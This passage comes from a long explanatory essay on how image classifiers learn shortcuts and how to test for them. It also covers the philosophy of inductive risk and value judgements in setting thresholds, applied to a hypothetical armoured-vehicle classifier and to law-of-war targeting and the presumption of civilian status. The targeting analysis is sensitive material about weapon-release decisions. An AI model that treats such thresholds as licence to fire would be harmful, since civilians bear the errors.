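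The shortcut in models for collapsed lung is more dangerous. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, the public collection that Autor and colleagues later used. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The area under the curve was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

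In the test set, 80 per cent of collapsed lungs had a drain, so the easier cases dominated the overall score. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the model was best at finding cases that doctors already knew about and worse at finding untreated ones, which can kill. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later reported that a model consistently gave higher scores for collapsed lung when a drain was present, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

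Make-up caused a similar problem in research on predicting gender from the iris. Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017), in *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, marked which pictures in a standard collection showed mascara or eyeliner, then trained networks with and without the mascara pictures. Mascara thickens and darkens the lashes, which often cover part of the iris. The researchers concluded that when a collection includes mascara, it is hard to know how much a classifier has learned from the iris and how much from the make-up.

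These studies are several years old. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined general-purpose and medically adapted models that handle both images and text, and found that a good average could hide a sharp drop in performance on particular findings. The main test used ChestX-ray14, whose labels come from written reports, so the researchers repeated it on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. Newer models therefore still have serious hidden weaknesses, but this doesn't establish that they rely on shortcuts, since a model can also fail on a disease because it never learned to recognise it.

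### Comparing subgroups

The easiest way to test for a shortcut is to break down results the team already has. For example, the team could sort the 10,000 vehicles from the original test by the type of ground they stood on.

| | On sand | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 94 | 6 |
| Armoured vehicles found | 93 (99%) | 2 (33%) |
| Unarmoured vehicles | 300 | 9,600 |
| False alarms | 150 (50%) | 48 (0.5%) |

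The totals are still 95 vehicles found and 198 false alarms, but the classifier errs as a sand detector would, missing tanks away from sand and raising false alarms over other vehicles on sand. With only six armoured vehicles away from sand, though, the true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent, so the team needs more such examples.

A classifier can do worse on one subgroup because its cases are harder, without relying on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a hip-fracture model that found 98.1 per cent of fractures overall but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures are hard to see, which is enough to explain the difference. Sensitivity might likewise be lower in orchards because branches hide the tanks.

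The team also needs to know which subgroups to compare. It can list them in advance, but the list will include only subgroups somebody thought of. It can have an expert look through the errors, which is how the radiologist found the drains. It can also use software to group the pictures by the network's internal activity and look for groups with many errors. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on pictures of collapsed lungs, 17 per cent of the pictures in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84 per cent in the low-error group. The same method found no useful division in a collection of bone X-rays.

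*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why both approaches can miss a problem. Hospital records don't include every image property that affects a model, such as small differences in how the machine took the image. Automatic grouping may miss these properties too, because training tends to remove such details from a network's internal activity.

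### Changing one thing at a time

The team can separate the effect of sand from that of branches by editing a picture. They start with a picture of a tank on sand that scores 0.95 and replace only the sand with grass. If the score falls to 0.02, the model was relying on the ground. The team should also put a bus on sand and see whether its score rises. Editing can leave a faint outline that affects the score by itself, so they should also paste the same tank onto a different patch of sand to check for this.

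D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 copies of a language model to score how similar two sentences are. They had each copy compare "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. All the copies did about equally well on the standard test, but the correlation between a copy's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A team therefore has to test the exact copy it will install, since another copy from the same training procedure may rely on a shortcut much more or much less.

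### Testing in a new place

Editing works only for features that somebody already suspects. Data from a new site can expose a shortcut that nobody thought of, because many things change there at once. For the same reason, a poor result at a new site doesn't identify the cause, which could be a shortcut, a different camera or a different way of labelling.

A good result at a new site can also mislead. In Zech and colleagues' study, the two models trained on a single hospital showed no clear drop in Indiana, but each did significantly worse at the hospital the other was trained on. A researcher who had tested them only in Indiana might have concluded that they worked anywhere. A classifier that detects sand instead of armoured vehicles would pass a test in a second desert, so the army should also test at a site where armoured vehicles are rarely on sand.

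### Right answers for the wrong reason

None of these tests explains a particular correct label. Sonna and Grastien's method in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* attempts this for medical classifiers that use a short list of yes-or-no features. It relies on abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of a patient's features that guarantees the model's label whatever the patient's other features are, with no feature in the set to spare. The software checks each patient who has the critical symptom and whom the model has classified correctly:

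1. The software holds the patient's other features fixed and varies the critical symptom. If the diagnosis can change, it depended on the symptom, and the case counts as aligned.
2. If the diagnosis can't change, the other features guarantee it without the symptom. The software removes them one at a time and puts back any that the guarantee needs. The features left over form an explanation that omits the critical symptom, and the case counts as misaligned.

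Sonna and Grastien tried this with simple models on two medical datasets. In the breast-cancer data, 180 of the 569 tumours had the critical property. Every model classified all 180 correctly, but even the best-aligned model passed the check for only about 14 per cent of them. In the heart-disease data, 37 of the 303 patients had the critical property. The models also classified all 37 correctly, and only about 6 to 14 per cent of the cases counted as misaligned. Sonna and Grastien did not pursue a third dataset, on mental health, because it had just 16 critical cases.

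The breast-cancer result is less alarming than it looks, because no doctor chose the critical symptoms. Sonna and Grastien found them by searching the training data for combinations of features that occurred with only one diagnosis. In the breast data, the combination was a low texture value and few indentations in the cell outlines, which usually suggests a benign tumour. The labels are probably reversed, since the standard dataset has 357 benign tumours and the paper reports 357 "positive" cases. The check still measures whether the models relied on that combination, but it is weak evidence about clinical reasoning.

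The check also doesn't quite test whether the critical symptom is enough by itself. Suppose the critical symptom is a turret, and a model reports any vehicle that has a turret *or* tracks. A turret is enough, but a tank with both fails the check, because the model would still report it without the turret. Another model might report only vehicles that have a turret *and* stand on sand. A tank on sand passes the check, because removing the turret would change the label, but the model will miss every tank in an orchard.

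Sonna and Grastien propose a looser standard, which accepts a case if at least one explanation includes the critical symptom. The first model meets this standard, but so does the second. A more direct test, which only the first model would pass, is to hold the turret fixed and vary everything else.

Such checks are practical for short lists of features. Eight yes-or-no features have only 256 combinations, but a picture has far too many possible combinations of pixel values to try. To use the method on the vehicle classifier, the team would first have to build a model that works from features such as "turret" and "tracks", and then trust whatever detects those features.

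### Consistent and erratic errors

Engineers can also check how much of a classifier's error is consistent (bias) and how much is erratic (variance), a division introduced in the previous section. *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026) treats failures dominated by bias as systematic misalignment and compares those dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to most questions from language models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions and programming. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In one model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, while their errors on the hardest questions tended to become more erratic, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance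 roughly in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged.

These models are now old, and a vehicle classifier doesn't reason at length, so the trends may not apply to it. The result on averaging is more useful. Suppose the team trains 20 copies of the classifier and shows them the tank in the orchard. If ten copies learned to recognise hulls and score the tank 0.98, while the other ten learned to recognise sand and score it 0.002, the average is about 0.49, far above the convoy's threshold of 0.01. If all 20 learned to recognise sand, the average is still 0.002, and the convoy gets no warning.

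Consistent error suggests misalignment but doesn't prove it. All 20 copies may miss a blurred tank because none of them can make it out. A wrong reference label can also make correct answers look like consistent errors. If an inspector records an excavator as armoured and all 20 copies correctly label it "not armoured", the test records 20 identical mistakes. Guo found wrong labels on most of the ImageNet photographs that every classifier in one group had apparently misclassified.

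Errors that vary from copy to copy don't rule out misalignment either. In the example with ten copies of each kind, the team will install only one. If that copy is a sand detector, it will miss tanks in orchards every time, even though the errors looked random when the copies were compared.

Bias can also come from two places. Hägele and colleagues distinguish the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective from the gap between that objective and what people intended. They believed the second gap was small in their own tasks. It is large for the classifier that ignores missile trucks, and a test that uses the same labelling rule as training will not count the ignored trucks as errors.

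### Matching the repair to the cause

More training data helps with a shortcut only if the new data break the link between the shortcut and the label. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues found that modest variety in the coin's position was enough. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. But Shah and colleagues knew that the coin's position was the problem, and they acknowledge that developers often fail to anticipate what variety is needed, even for image classifiers.

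The list below starts with the causes that are easiest to check. If misalignment means a lasting difference between the rule a system follows and the rule its deployers intend, the wrong threshold, both kinds of shortcut and the poor labelling rule are misalignments. The other entries are usually inaccuracies.

| Cause of the wrong label | What testers would find | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The reference label is wrong | A fresh inspection agrees with the classifier | Correct the label and score the test again; retrain if the training labels share the error |
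| The installed threshold is wrong | The score would have given the right label at the approved threshold | Correct the setting |
| The base rate has changed | The model ranks vehicles as well as before, but its scores no longer match observed frequencies | Recalibrate the scores |
| The picture lacks the necessary information | Analysts can't identify the vehicle either | Improve the sensor, or refer such pictures to a person who has other evidence |
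| The camera or weather has changed | Errors rise across many kinds of vehicle after the change | Restrict use until the team has trained and tested the model on pictures from the new conditions |
| The training pictures lack a type of vehicle | The model misses plated lorries on every kind of ground | Add examples of that type and retrain |
| The training data favour a shortcut | Scores change with the background, and nearly all copies make the same errors | Add tanks away from sand and other vehicles on sand, then retrain |
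| The training data fit several rules equally well | Copies agree on the ordinary test but disagree on edited pictures or at new sites | Add pictures on which the rules disagree; choose a copy by its results on such pictures, or average several copies |
| The labelling rule doesn't match the purpose | The classifier follows the rule, but convoys still meet missile trucks without warning | Rewrite the rule, relabel the pictures and retrain |

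## Can the builders leave the moral judgement to the users?

Whoever approves a threshold has to decide how bad a missed tank is compared with a false alarm. If the builders don't want to make that judgement, they could supply a probability for each vehicle and let each unit apply its own threshold, as the convoy and the firing unit do. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can hand over moral judgements in this way. They use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

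### Rudner's argument

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid such judgements. ("Qua" means "as", and this Rudner is not the co-author of *Key Concepts in AI Safety*.) His argument runs as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
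4. How strong is enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis makes a value judgement.

For the fourth step, Rudner said that we would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

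Others had argued that science involves values because scientists choose what to study and have personal biases. Rudner found these arguments weak because a critic can reply that the choice of topic comes before the research and that bias is a fault to correct. Accepting a hypothesis, by contrast, is part of the research.

When the vehicle classifier reports "armoured", a convoy turns round, so the label works like an accepted hypothesis. An engineer who leaves the threshold at the software's default of 0.5 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, perhaps without thinking about it. Rudner warned that making these decisions unconsciously leaves an essential part of scientific method "scientifically out of control".

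Rudner's argument also applies to testing. Testers who accept a 1 per cent chance of passing an unreliable system need about 46,000 error-free trials, compared with 30,000 in the earlier example, which accepted a 5 per cent chance. Rudner quoted a remark from a statistics textbook that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should work out how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence, rather than accept or reject it, and leave other people to decide what to do about it.

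His main reason was that the same mistake can be worse in one use than in another. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A mistake would be much worse if the vaccine were for children than if it were for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive it. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch once and for all will apply the wrong standard for either the doctor treating the children or the vet treating the monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability instead, both can use it.

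People can also act on a hypothesis without first accepting it as certain. Jeffrey's example is a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If getting wet would be as bad as skating would be good, the skater should try the ice, because 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 is greater than zero, the value of staying on the bank.

A classifier that outputs calibrated probabilities looks a lot like Jeffrey's scientist. When it gives a vehicle a probability of 0.83, the convoy and the firing unit reach opposite decisions from that number, as the doctor and the vet do. Jeffrey was less sure of his view than people often assume. He said he was not presenting it as "a fully satisfactory position", and Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* (draft, December 2025) that Jeffrey also saw "great difficulties" in it.

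### Is reporting a probability enough?

Rudner had answered this reply three years before Jeffrey made it. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p. This second hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough.

This seems too strong as a claim about all probabilities. The network calculates 0.83 without accepting anything, and a person can be fairly confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But it is a good objection to the builders' claim that their scores are calibrated.

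Suppose the builders check 1,000 vehicles with scores of about 0.005 and find that 5 are armoured. This matches the scores, but the true share could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 1.2 per cent, a range that includes the convoy's threshold of 1 per cent. Checking 10,000 such vehicles and finding 50 armoured would narrow the range to about 0.37 to 0.66 per cent. The builders have to decide whether the smaller check is good enough, and if they are wrong, convoys will miss warnings. The firing unit would be unaffected, because its threshold is 0.99. Builders who can do only one large check must therefore choose which unit's part of the scale to examine.

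The builders could publish the range instead of a single figure. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) describes the philosopher Betz's similar reply that scientists need not judge how much certainty is enough if they state their uncertainty fully. Publishing the range is honest, but the convoy can't tell from a range of 0.16 to 1.2 per cent whether to turn round.

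Someone still has to decide whether the range warrants a warning. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revived Rudner's conclusion partly by considering the form in which scientists must communicate their results. If drivers found the probabilities confusing and the builders replaced them with a green, amber or red light, the builders would be setting thresholds again.

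Isaac Levi defended scientists' moral neutrality in another way. According to Kaivanto and Steel, he agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but held that only scientific values, such as simplicity and explanatory scope, should guide them. This view suits researchers comparing two network designs for a journal article. It helps a supplier less, because "this vehicle is armoured" explains very little and a driver may act on it within minutes.

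A supplier could try to ignore consequences by reporting whichever class is more probable, but that means using a threshold of 0.5, which worked badly for both the convoy and the firing unit.

### Judgements in the labels

Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists take inductive risks well before they accept a final hypothesis, when they accept "methodologies, data, and interpretations". For example, a researcher may have to record an unclear growth as malignant or not, and a mistake in either direction can affect the conclusion and the people who rely on it. If Douglas is right, Jeffrey's scientist has already made value judgements by the time they have a probability to report.

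The vehicle classifier has the same problem with vehicles under tarpaulins. Suppose three analysts label 1,000 pictures of covered vehicles. They agree that 5 show armour and that 950 do not, but they disagree about the other 45. The share of pictures labelled "armoured" is 0.5 per cent if the team labels the disputed vehicles "not armoured", and 5 per cent if it labels them "armoured" to be safe.

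Assume that a model can't distinguish these pictures any further. A model trained on the first set of labels will give a covered vehicle a score of 0.005, and one trained on the second will give it 0.05. Each model is perfectly calibrated against its own reference labels. The convoy applies its threshold of 0.01 to both and gets a warning only from the second.

The team could reduce the problem by recording the analysts' disagreement. A model could then estimate the probability that all three analysts would see armour and the probability that at least one would. An inspector who lifted the tarpaulins could remove the problem, because the team would no longer need a policy for doubtful cases. Douglas's point therefore applies most strongly where the true class is hard to establish, as it usually is on a supply road in wartime.

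### Many calibrated probabilities for one vehicle

A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless. If 1 vehicle in 100 on a road is armoured, a model that gave every vehicle a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help users tell which vehicles are armoured.

The sand detector can be calibrated too. In the test that sorted 10,000 vehicles by the ground they stood on, 94 of the 394 vehicles on sand were armoured, compared with 6 of the 9,606 elsewhere. A model that used only the ground would give vehicles on sand a score of 0.24 and all others 0.0006, and both scores would match the observed frequencies. A tank in an orchard would get 0.0006, so the officer at headquarters could choose the right threshold for the convoy and still send it past that tank without a warning.

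Jeffrey wanted probabilities based on the available evidence, but a classifier's probability depends on which evidence its builders collected and which of it the training happened to use. When the builders choose whether to spend their budget on pictures of orchards or of snow, they affect which convoys get reliable warnings, and a user can't undo that choice by moving a threshold.

The class list restricts users in the same way. If the model gives only the probability that a vehicle is armoured, an officer who wants to know whether the vehicle can attack a convoy has no probability to set a threshold on. Jeffrey's critics and defenders could both treat the choice of classes as a choice of research question, made before the inference starts, but that timing makes little difference to the officer.

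The builders also have to decide when to stop training. A network that trains for too long learns peculiarities of its training pictures, so engineers usually stop when its results on other pictures no longer improve. But some results can keep improving after others have stopped. Suppose the average loss is lowest after ten passes through the data, but the model keeps getting better at finding tanks among trees until the fourteenth. The engineers must choose between a model that is slightly better on most vehicles and one that is better on the tanks among trees, which convoys are most likely to meet without warning.

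### Karaca on building a classifier

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argued that people have to make social value judgements when they build a two-class classifier. Many models fit the training data, so the builders must make choices that the data don't settle, such as how heavily to penalise each kind of error in training.

Karaca's main example is a bank that classifies loan applicants as low-risk or high-risk. A cautious bank will consider it worse to lend to someone who defaults than to turn away a good customer, while a bank more willing to take risks will think the opposite. If engineers build these preferences into training, the same data will produce a different model for each bank. The engineers therefore need to know the bank's "inductive risk profile", Karaca's term for how much risk of these errors the users can tolerate.

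Karaca thought this conflicted with Jeffrey's division of labour, because the value judgement comes before there is a finished model with results to report. The argument is convincing for the model in the bank example, which outputs only "accept" or "reject". It is less convincing for a model that outputs probabilities, because engineers can leave the costs out of training and let the bank apply them afterwards. In Autor and colleagues' experiments, this produced slightly better results than putting the costs into the loss function.

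Karaca also agreed with Jeffrey on one point, that measuring how well a model fits its test data is "purely epistemic" (concerned only with what is true), since testers just compare the model's labels with the reference labels. Values come in when someone asks whether the fit is good enough for the intended use. But the tarpaulin example shows that the reference labels may already contain a judgement, even though comparing the labels is only counting.

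It is harder to agree that the reasons for choosing a performance measure are purely epistemic, as Karaca also claimed. One of the two measures he discussed was the F1 score, which engineers often use for rare classes. It combines precision and sensitivity, and its formula is

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

The F1 score gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives. For the 100,000 vehicles, it is 0.37 at the convoy's threshold, 0.84 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.57 at the firing unit's threshold. An engineer who tuned the system for the best F1 score would choose 0.5, which suits neither unit.

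### How much follows from underdetermination?

Some philosophers make a broader claim than Karaca's. Sterkenburg discusses Johnson's argument that data never determine a general conclusion, so every learning algorithm needs further assumptions. Johnson argues that nobody can cleanly separate assumptions that serve truth from those that reflect social values, and concludes that learning algorithms are deeply value-laden. Dotan reaches a similar conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning method does badly in some possible situations.

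Sterkenburg finds both arguments too hasty, because an assumption that goes beyond the data can still be an assumption about facts. One of his examples is a network that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere, and that a digit stays the same if it shifts slightly. These are beliefs about images, and the builders adopted them to make the network more accurate. The vehicle classifier can use the same assumptions, since a tank in the corner of a picture is still a tank. They don't depend on how bad the officer thinks a miss would be, so there would be no point in asking the officer to decide on them.

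But Sterkenburg accepts part of the conclusion. Builders also make choices for convenience or to save computing time, and the search for truth doesn't determine these choices. LeCun and colleagues, for example, used squared error because they could not train directly on the number of misclassified digits. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such choices should be classed with ethical and social values.

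For a model that can't learn everything, even a practical choice of loss can affect who gets hurt. Suppose training can correct only one of two mistakes, each affecting the same number of vehicles:

| True probability | Model's score | Fall in logarithmic loss if corrected | Fall in squared error if corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.01 |

Training with the logarithmic loss favours correcting the first mistake, and training with squared error favours correcting the second. The convoy needs the first correction, because a score of 0.002 is below its warning threshold and 0.02 is above it. The second makes no difference, because the convoy gets a warning at either 0.4 or 0.5. Neither formula takes account of the convoy or the consequences of errors, and both would lead to the true probabilities if the model could learn perfectly.

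Sterkenburg does not try to refute the argument from inductive risk, and notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest of its kind. He concentrates on the learning algorithm, and admits that it may be impossible to separate the algorithm neatly from the choices around it. So he and Karaca disagree less than it first appears. A builder can have good factual reasons for a network's design and still need a value judgement about the errors it will make.

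### Why values alone cannot set a threshold

Even if the builders hand over a raw score and the users know exactly how bad each error is, the users can't set the threshold without the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel make this point with signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of how to tell a signal from noise. They complain that the philosophical debate about inductive risk has largely ignored base rates.

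In their model, the scores of people with and without a disease form two overlapping bell curves. The expected cost is lowest at the point where the slope of the ROC curve equals

(share without the disease / share with it) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Each cost here is the difference between a wrong answer and the right one. A larger result means a stricter threshold.

Kaivanto and Steel apply this to tuberculosis, using a 1971 estimate that missing a case is 400 times as bad as raising a false alarm. They assume the same fairly weak test and that same ratio in three places, so their figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not medical advice.

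| Place | Cases per 100,000 people | Best false positive rate | Resulting sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 2% | 14% |
| Romania | 118 | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 870 | 78% | 96% |

In the United States, the best threshold misses 86 per cent of cases, even though each miss is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. Given that ratio, a person in any of the three places should count as positive only if their probability of having the disease is at least 1/401, or about 0.25 per cent. An American has a probability of only 0.05 per cent before the test, so the result has to multiply the odds by five to reach that probability. Someone in Lusaka starts above it, at 0.87 per cent, and should count as positive unless the test gives fairly good evidence against the disease.

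This agrees with the earlier formula for a probability threshold, which depends only on how bad each kind of error is, because a calibrated probability, unlike a raw score, already includes the base rate. That base rate comes from the builders' calibration data, so users on another road need to know it to correct the probabilities for their own traffic.

Kaivanto and Steel also work backwards from an existing threshold to the values that would justify it. Suppose a supplier sets the vehicle classifier to a false positive rate of 5 per cent on every road, and the average scores of armoured and unarmoured vehicles are two standard deviations apart. If 1 vehicle in 100 is armoured, this is the best setting for someone who thinks a miss is 27 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 1,000 is armoured, it is the best setting only for someone who thinks a miss is about 275 times as bad. Kaivanto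 and Steel stress that the implied values need not be anyone's reason for choosing the threshold, which may come from habit.

A better classifier makes the users' values matter less, but it has to be very good. In the same bell-curve model, with 1 vehicle in 100 armoured, the convoy's best threshold detects 84 per cent of armoured vehicles and the firing unit's detects 0.02 per cent. If the average scores of armoured and unarmoured vehicles were six standard deviations apart instead of two, the figures would be 99.9 and 93 per cent.

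The users who make the moral judgement may not be the only people it affects. The tuberculosis estimate came from asking physicians how they valued correct and incorrect diagnoses, and they considered their own self-esteem, reputation and professional fee as well as the benefits to the patient and society. Leaving the judgement to doctors is therefore different from leaving it to patients. Similarly, when the firing unit sets its own threshold, the passengers on the bus have no say in it.

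### What users can take over, and what they need to know

Jeffrey's division of labour works well for setting the threshold, because users usually know more than the builders about how badly an error would affect them and about the traffic on their road. But it works badly for the choices that shaped the probabilities. Users can influence those only if the builders consult them before training, which Karaca also recommends.

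The builders can still disclose their choices after training. Rudner thought objectivity required "becoming precise about what value judgments are being and might have been made". Karaca adds that this is possible even when nobody can fully explain how training adjusted a neural network's millions of weights. The builders can write down which data, classes and loss function they used, and why.

| Judgement | Can users take it over? | What builders should disclose |
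|---|---|---|
| How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm | Yes, if the system outputs probabilities | Any default threshold, and any cost weights used in training |
| How common the class is | Yes | The base rate in the calibration data |
| Whether the probabilities are accurate enough | Partly, by testing them on their own cases | How many cases the builders checked near each likely threshold, and the range of error |
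| Which classes to use and how to label doubtful cases | Only before training | The labelling rule, and how many labels were in dispute |
| Which training pictures to collect | Only before training, or by paying for more | Places, seasons, sensors and the number of examples of each |
| Which loss function to use and when to stop training | No, in practice | The choice, the reason for it and results for the cases users care about most |
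| Which factual assumptions to build into the network | No, and they have little reason to want to | The assumptions, and where they may fail |

The builders also have to decide whether to release the system at all. Suppose they know that its training data included only six armoured vehicles away from sand. They can document this and let headquarters decide whether to use the system on farmland. But if they supply it for that purpose, they have already judged that its probabilities are good enough for someone to act on when a mistake could lead to the loss of a convoy.

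## Which moral choices remain once the costs are fixed?

Suppose headquarters and the firing unit have each decided how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm (the cost ratio), and each has the right threshold for its own road. People still have to decide whether "armoured" is the class that matters, who should bear the remaining errors, how many errors are acceptable, and whether a machine should make the decision. The cost ratio doesn't settle these questions because it takes the class and the use of the system as given, and counts every false alarm equally, whoever is in the vehicle.

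### From "armoured vehicle" to "lawful target"

The firing unit needs to know which vehicles it may lawfully attack, and it can't learn this from a correct "armoured" label alone. Vans that carry cash for banks are armoured, as are many of the cars that journalists and aid workers use in wars. A tank is still armoured while its crew is climbing out to surrender.

The law of war begins with the principle of distinction. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

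Schmitt and Schauss (2019) explain in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that both tests leave room for doubt. An infrared image may not show whether a vehicle is military or civilian. A house that once held weapons may be empty now, or the enemy may plan to use it again. Enemy troops may be about to cross a remote bridge, but destroying it might not hinder them at all. A better image classifier would help with the vehicle, but much less with the house, where the answer depends on what people inside are doing or intend to do, and hardly at all with the bridge, where it depends on the enemy's other routes.

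The law also protects civilians from attack except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Someone digging beside a road could be burying a bomb or repairing a drain, and the unit can't tell which from the label "person digging", even when the classifier is correct.

A developer could train a model to output "lawful target" directly, using pictures that military lawyers had labelled. But the lawyers would have judged each vehicle in the circumstances of that day, including facts the picture didn't show. The model would learn what lawful targets had tended to look like, and the moral and legal judgement would remain, hidden in the reference labels. It seems safer to have the classifier output "armoured" and leave the question of whether the vehicle is a lawful target visibly open.

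### Can a number express doubt?

Additional Protocol I says what to do when the answer is uncertain. Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. The attacker must presume that the enemy isn't using them for military action. (The presumption helps only if somebody has a doubt, and by the officials' account few people doubted the Minab record.)

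Few lawyers read these rules literally. A literal reading would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, so the threshold would be a probability of 1. There is general agreement that an attacker doesn't need absolute conviction, but little agreement beyond that. Articles of War's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) collects states' positions. One state declared when it joined the treaty that the rule applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available facts. Another state's military manual protects people until its forces are sure that they are not civilians. A third would weigh the remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

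A lawyer would have little guidance for turning one of these phrases into a threshold. Criminal courts have used "beyond a reasonable doubt" for far longer, and judges still disagree about what it means as a number. Judicature's *Legal Standards by the Numbers* cites a 1971 study in which judges expressed the standard as a percentage. Their answers split into three groups of roughly equal size, one of which answered 100 per cent.

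Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the 2019 article, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single number. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), he argues that an attacker may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable, and must accept less when a mistake would harm more civilians. The legal test is whether a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would go ahead. The US military's law-of-war manual, revised in 2023, lists some of the circumstances that may count: the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* also concludes that the legal minimum varies with conditions on the ground.

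This argument rules out a fixed threshold, but it comes close to the formula for the cheapest threshold with costs that change from case to case. Let V be the value of destroying a real target and H the harm of hitting a civilian one by mistake. These take the places of the costs of a miss and a false alarm, so an attack is worthwhile when

p > H / (H + V).

If V and H are both 100, the threshold is 0.5. Schmitt would also discount the target's value by the chance that the weapon destroys it and the chance that destroying it has the desired effect. If those chances are 70 and 50 per cent, V falls to 35 and the threshold rises to 0.74. Schmitt and Schauss wrote their approach as formulae too, but they warned readers not to treat targeting as a mechanical calculation and declined to say how much certainty is enough.

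The formula has a serious flaw in how it handles doubt: if the possible target is valuable enough, an attack is permitted even on a building that is probably civilian. Suppose the building may be the enemy's main headquarters, so that V is 400 while H is still 100. The threshold then drops to 0.2, which is hard to reconcile with any presumption of civilian status. Schmitt himself, with Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, wrote in 2016 that the presumption should apply at least where most of the evidence points to civilian status, or where the officer is not "fairly confident" that the target is lawful. To respect this, the firing unit would need a minimum probability that applies however valuable the target is. The minimum would have to be above 0.5, but the cost ratio can't determine how far above.

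Base rates cause another difficulty. If dust completely hides a vehicle on a road where 95 of every 100 vehicles are military, a calibrated model should give it a score of 0.95, although the picture contains no evidence about that vehicle. The revised American manual tells commanders to presume that a person is a civilian if they have no information indicating otherwise. A commander might reasonably count the other traffic as information, since the law refers to circumstances. But then a family fleeing along that road would lose its protection because of who else was using it. The specification could deal with this by requiring evidence from the vehicle itself as well as a high score. For example, the picture might have to raise the odds that the vehicle is military at least tenfold.

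A single probability can also hide a disagreement. Abrams, in *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors*, proposes that a person deciding whether guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt must consider both how probable guilt seems to them and other probabilities that they don't share but find reasonable. Suppose 18 of 20 copies of a vehicle classifier give a vehicle a score of 0.99 and the other two give it 0.3. The average is 0.92. If the two outliers are the only copies that learned to recognise a red cross on a roof, an analyst who sees only the average won't know there is good reason for doubt.

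A minimum score can therefore stop the unit from attacking anything that scores below it, but a score above it shouldn't count as permission to fire.

### Two districts with equal precision

Even a unit that has chosen its class and its minimum probability will make some errors, and they may fall mostly on one group of people. Suppose the system covers two districts. Half the vehicles in the river district are armoured, compared with a fifth of those in the hill district. In tests, its sensitivity and precision are both 80 per cent in each district, which looks like equal treatment. These are the results for 1,000 vehicles in each:

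| | River district | Hill district |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 500 | 200 |
| Armoured vehicles found | 400 | 160 |
| Total alarms | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| Unarmoured vehicles | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

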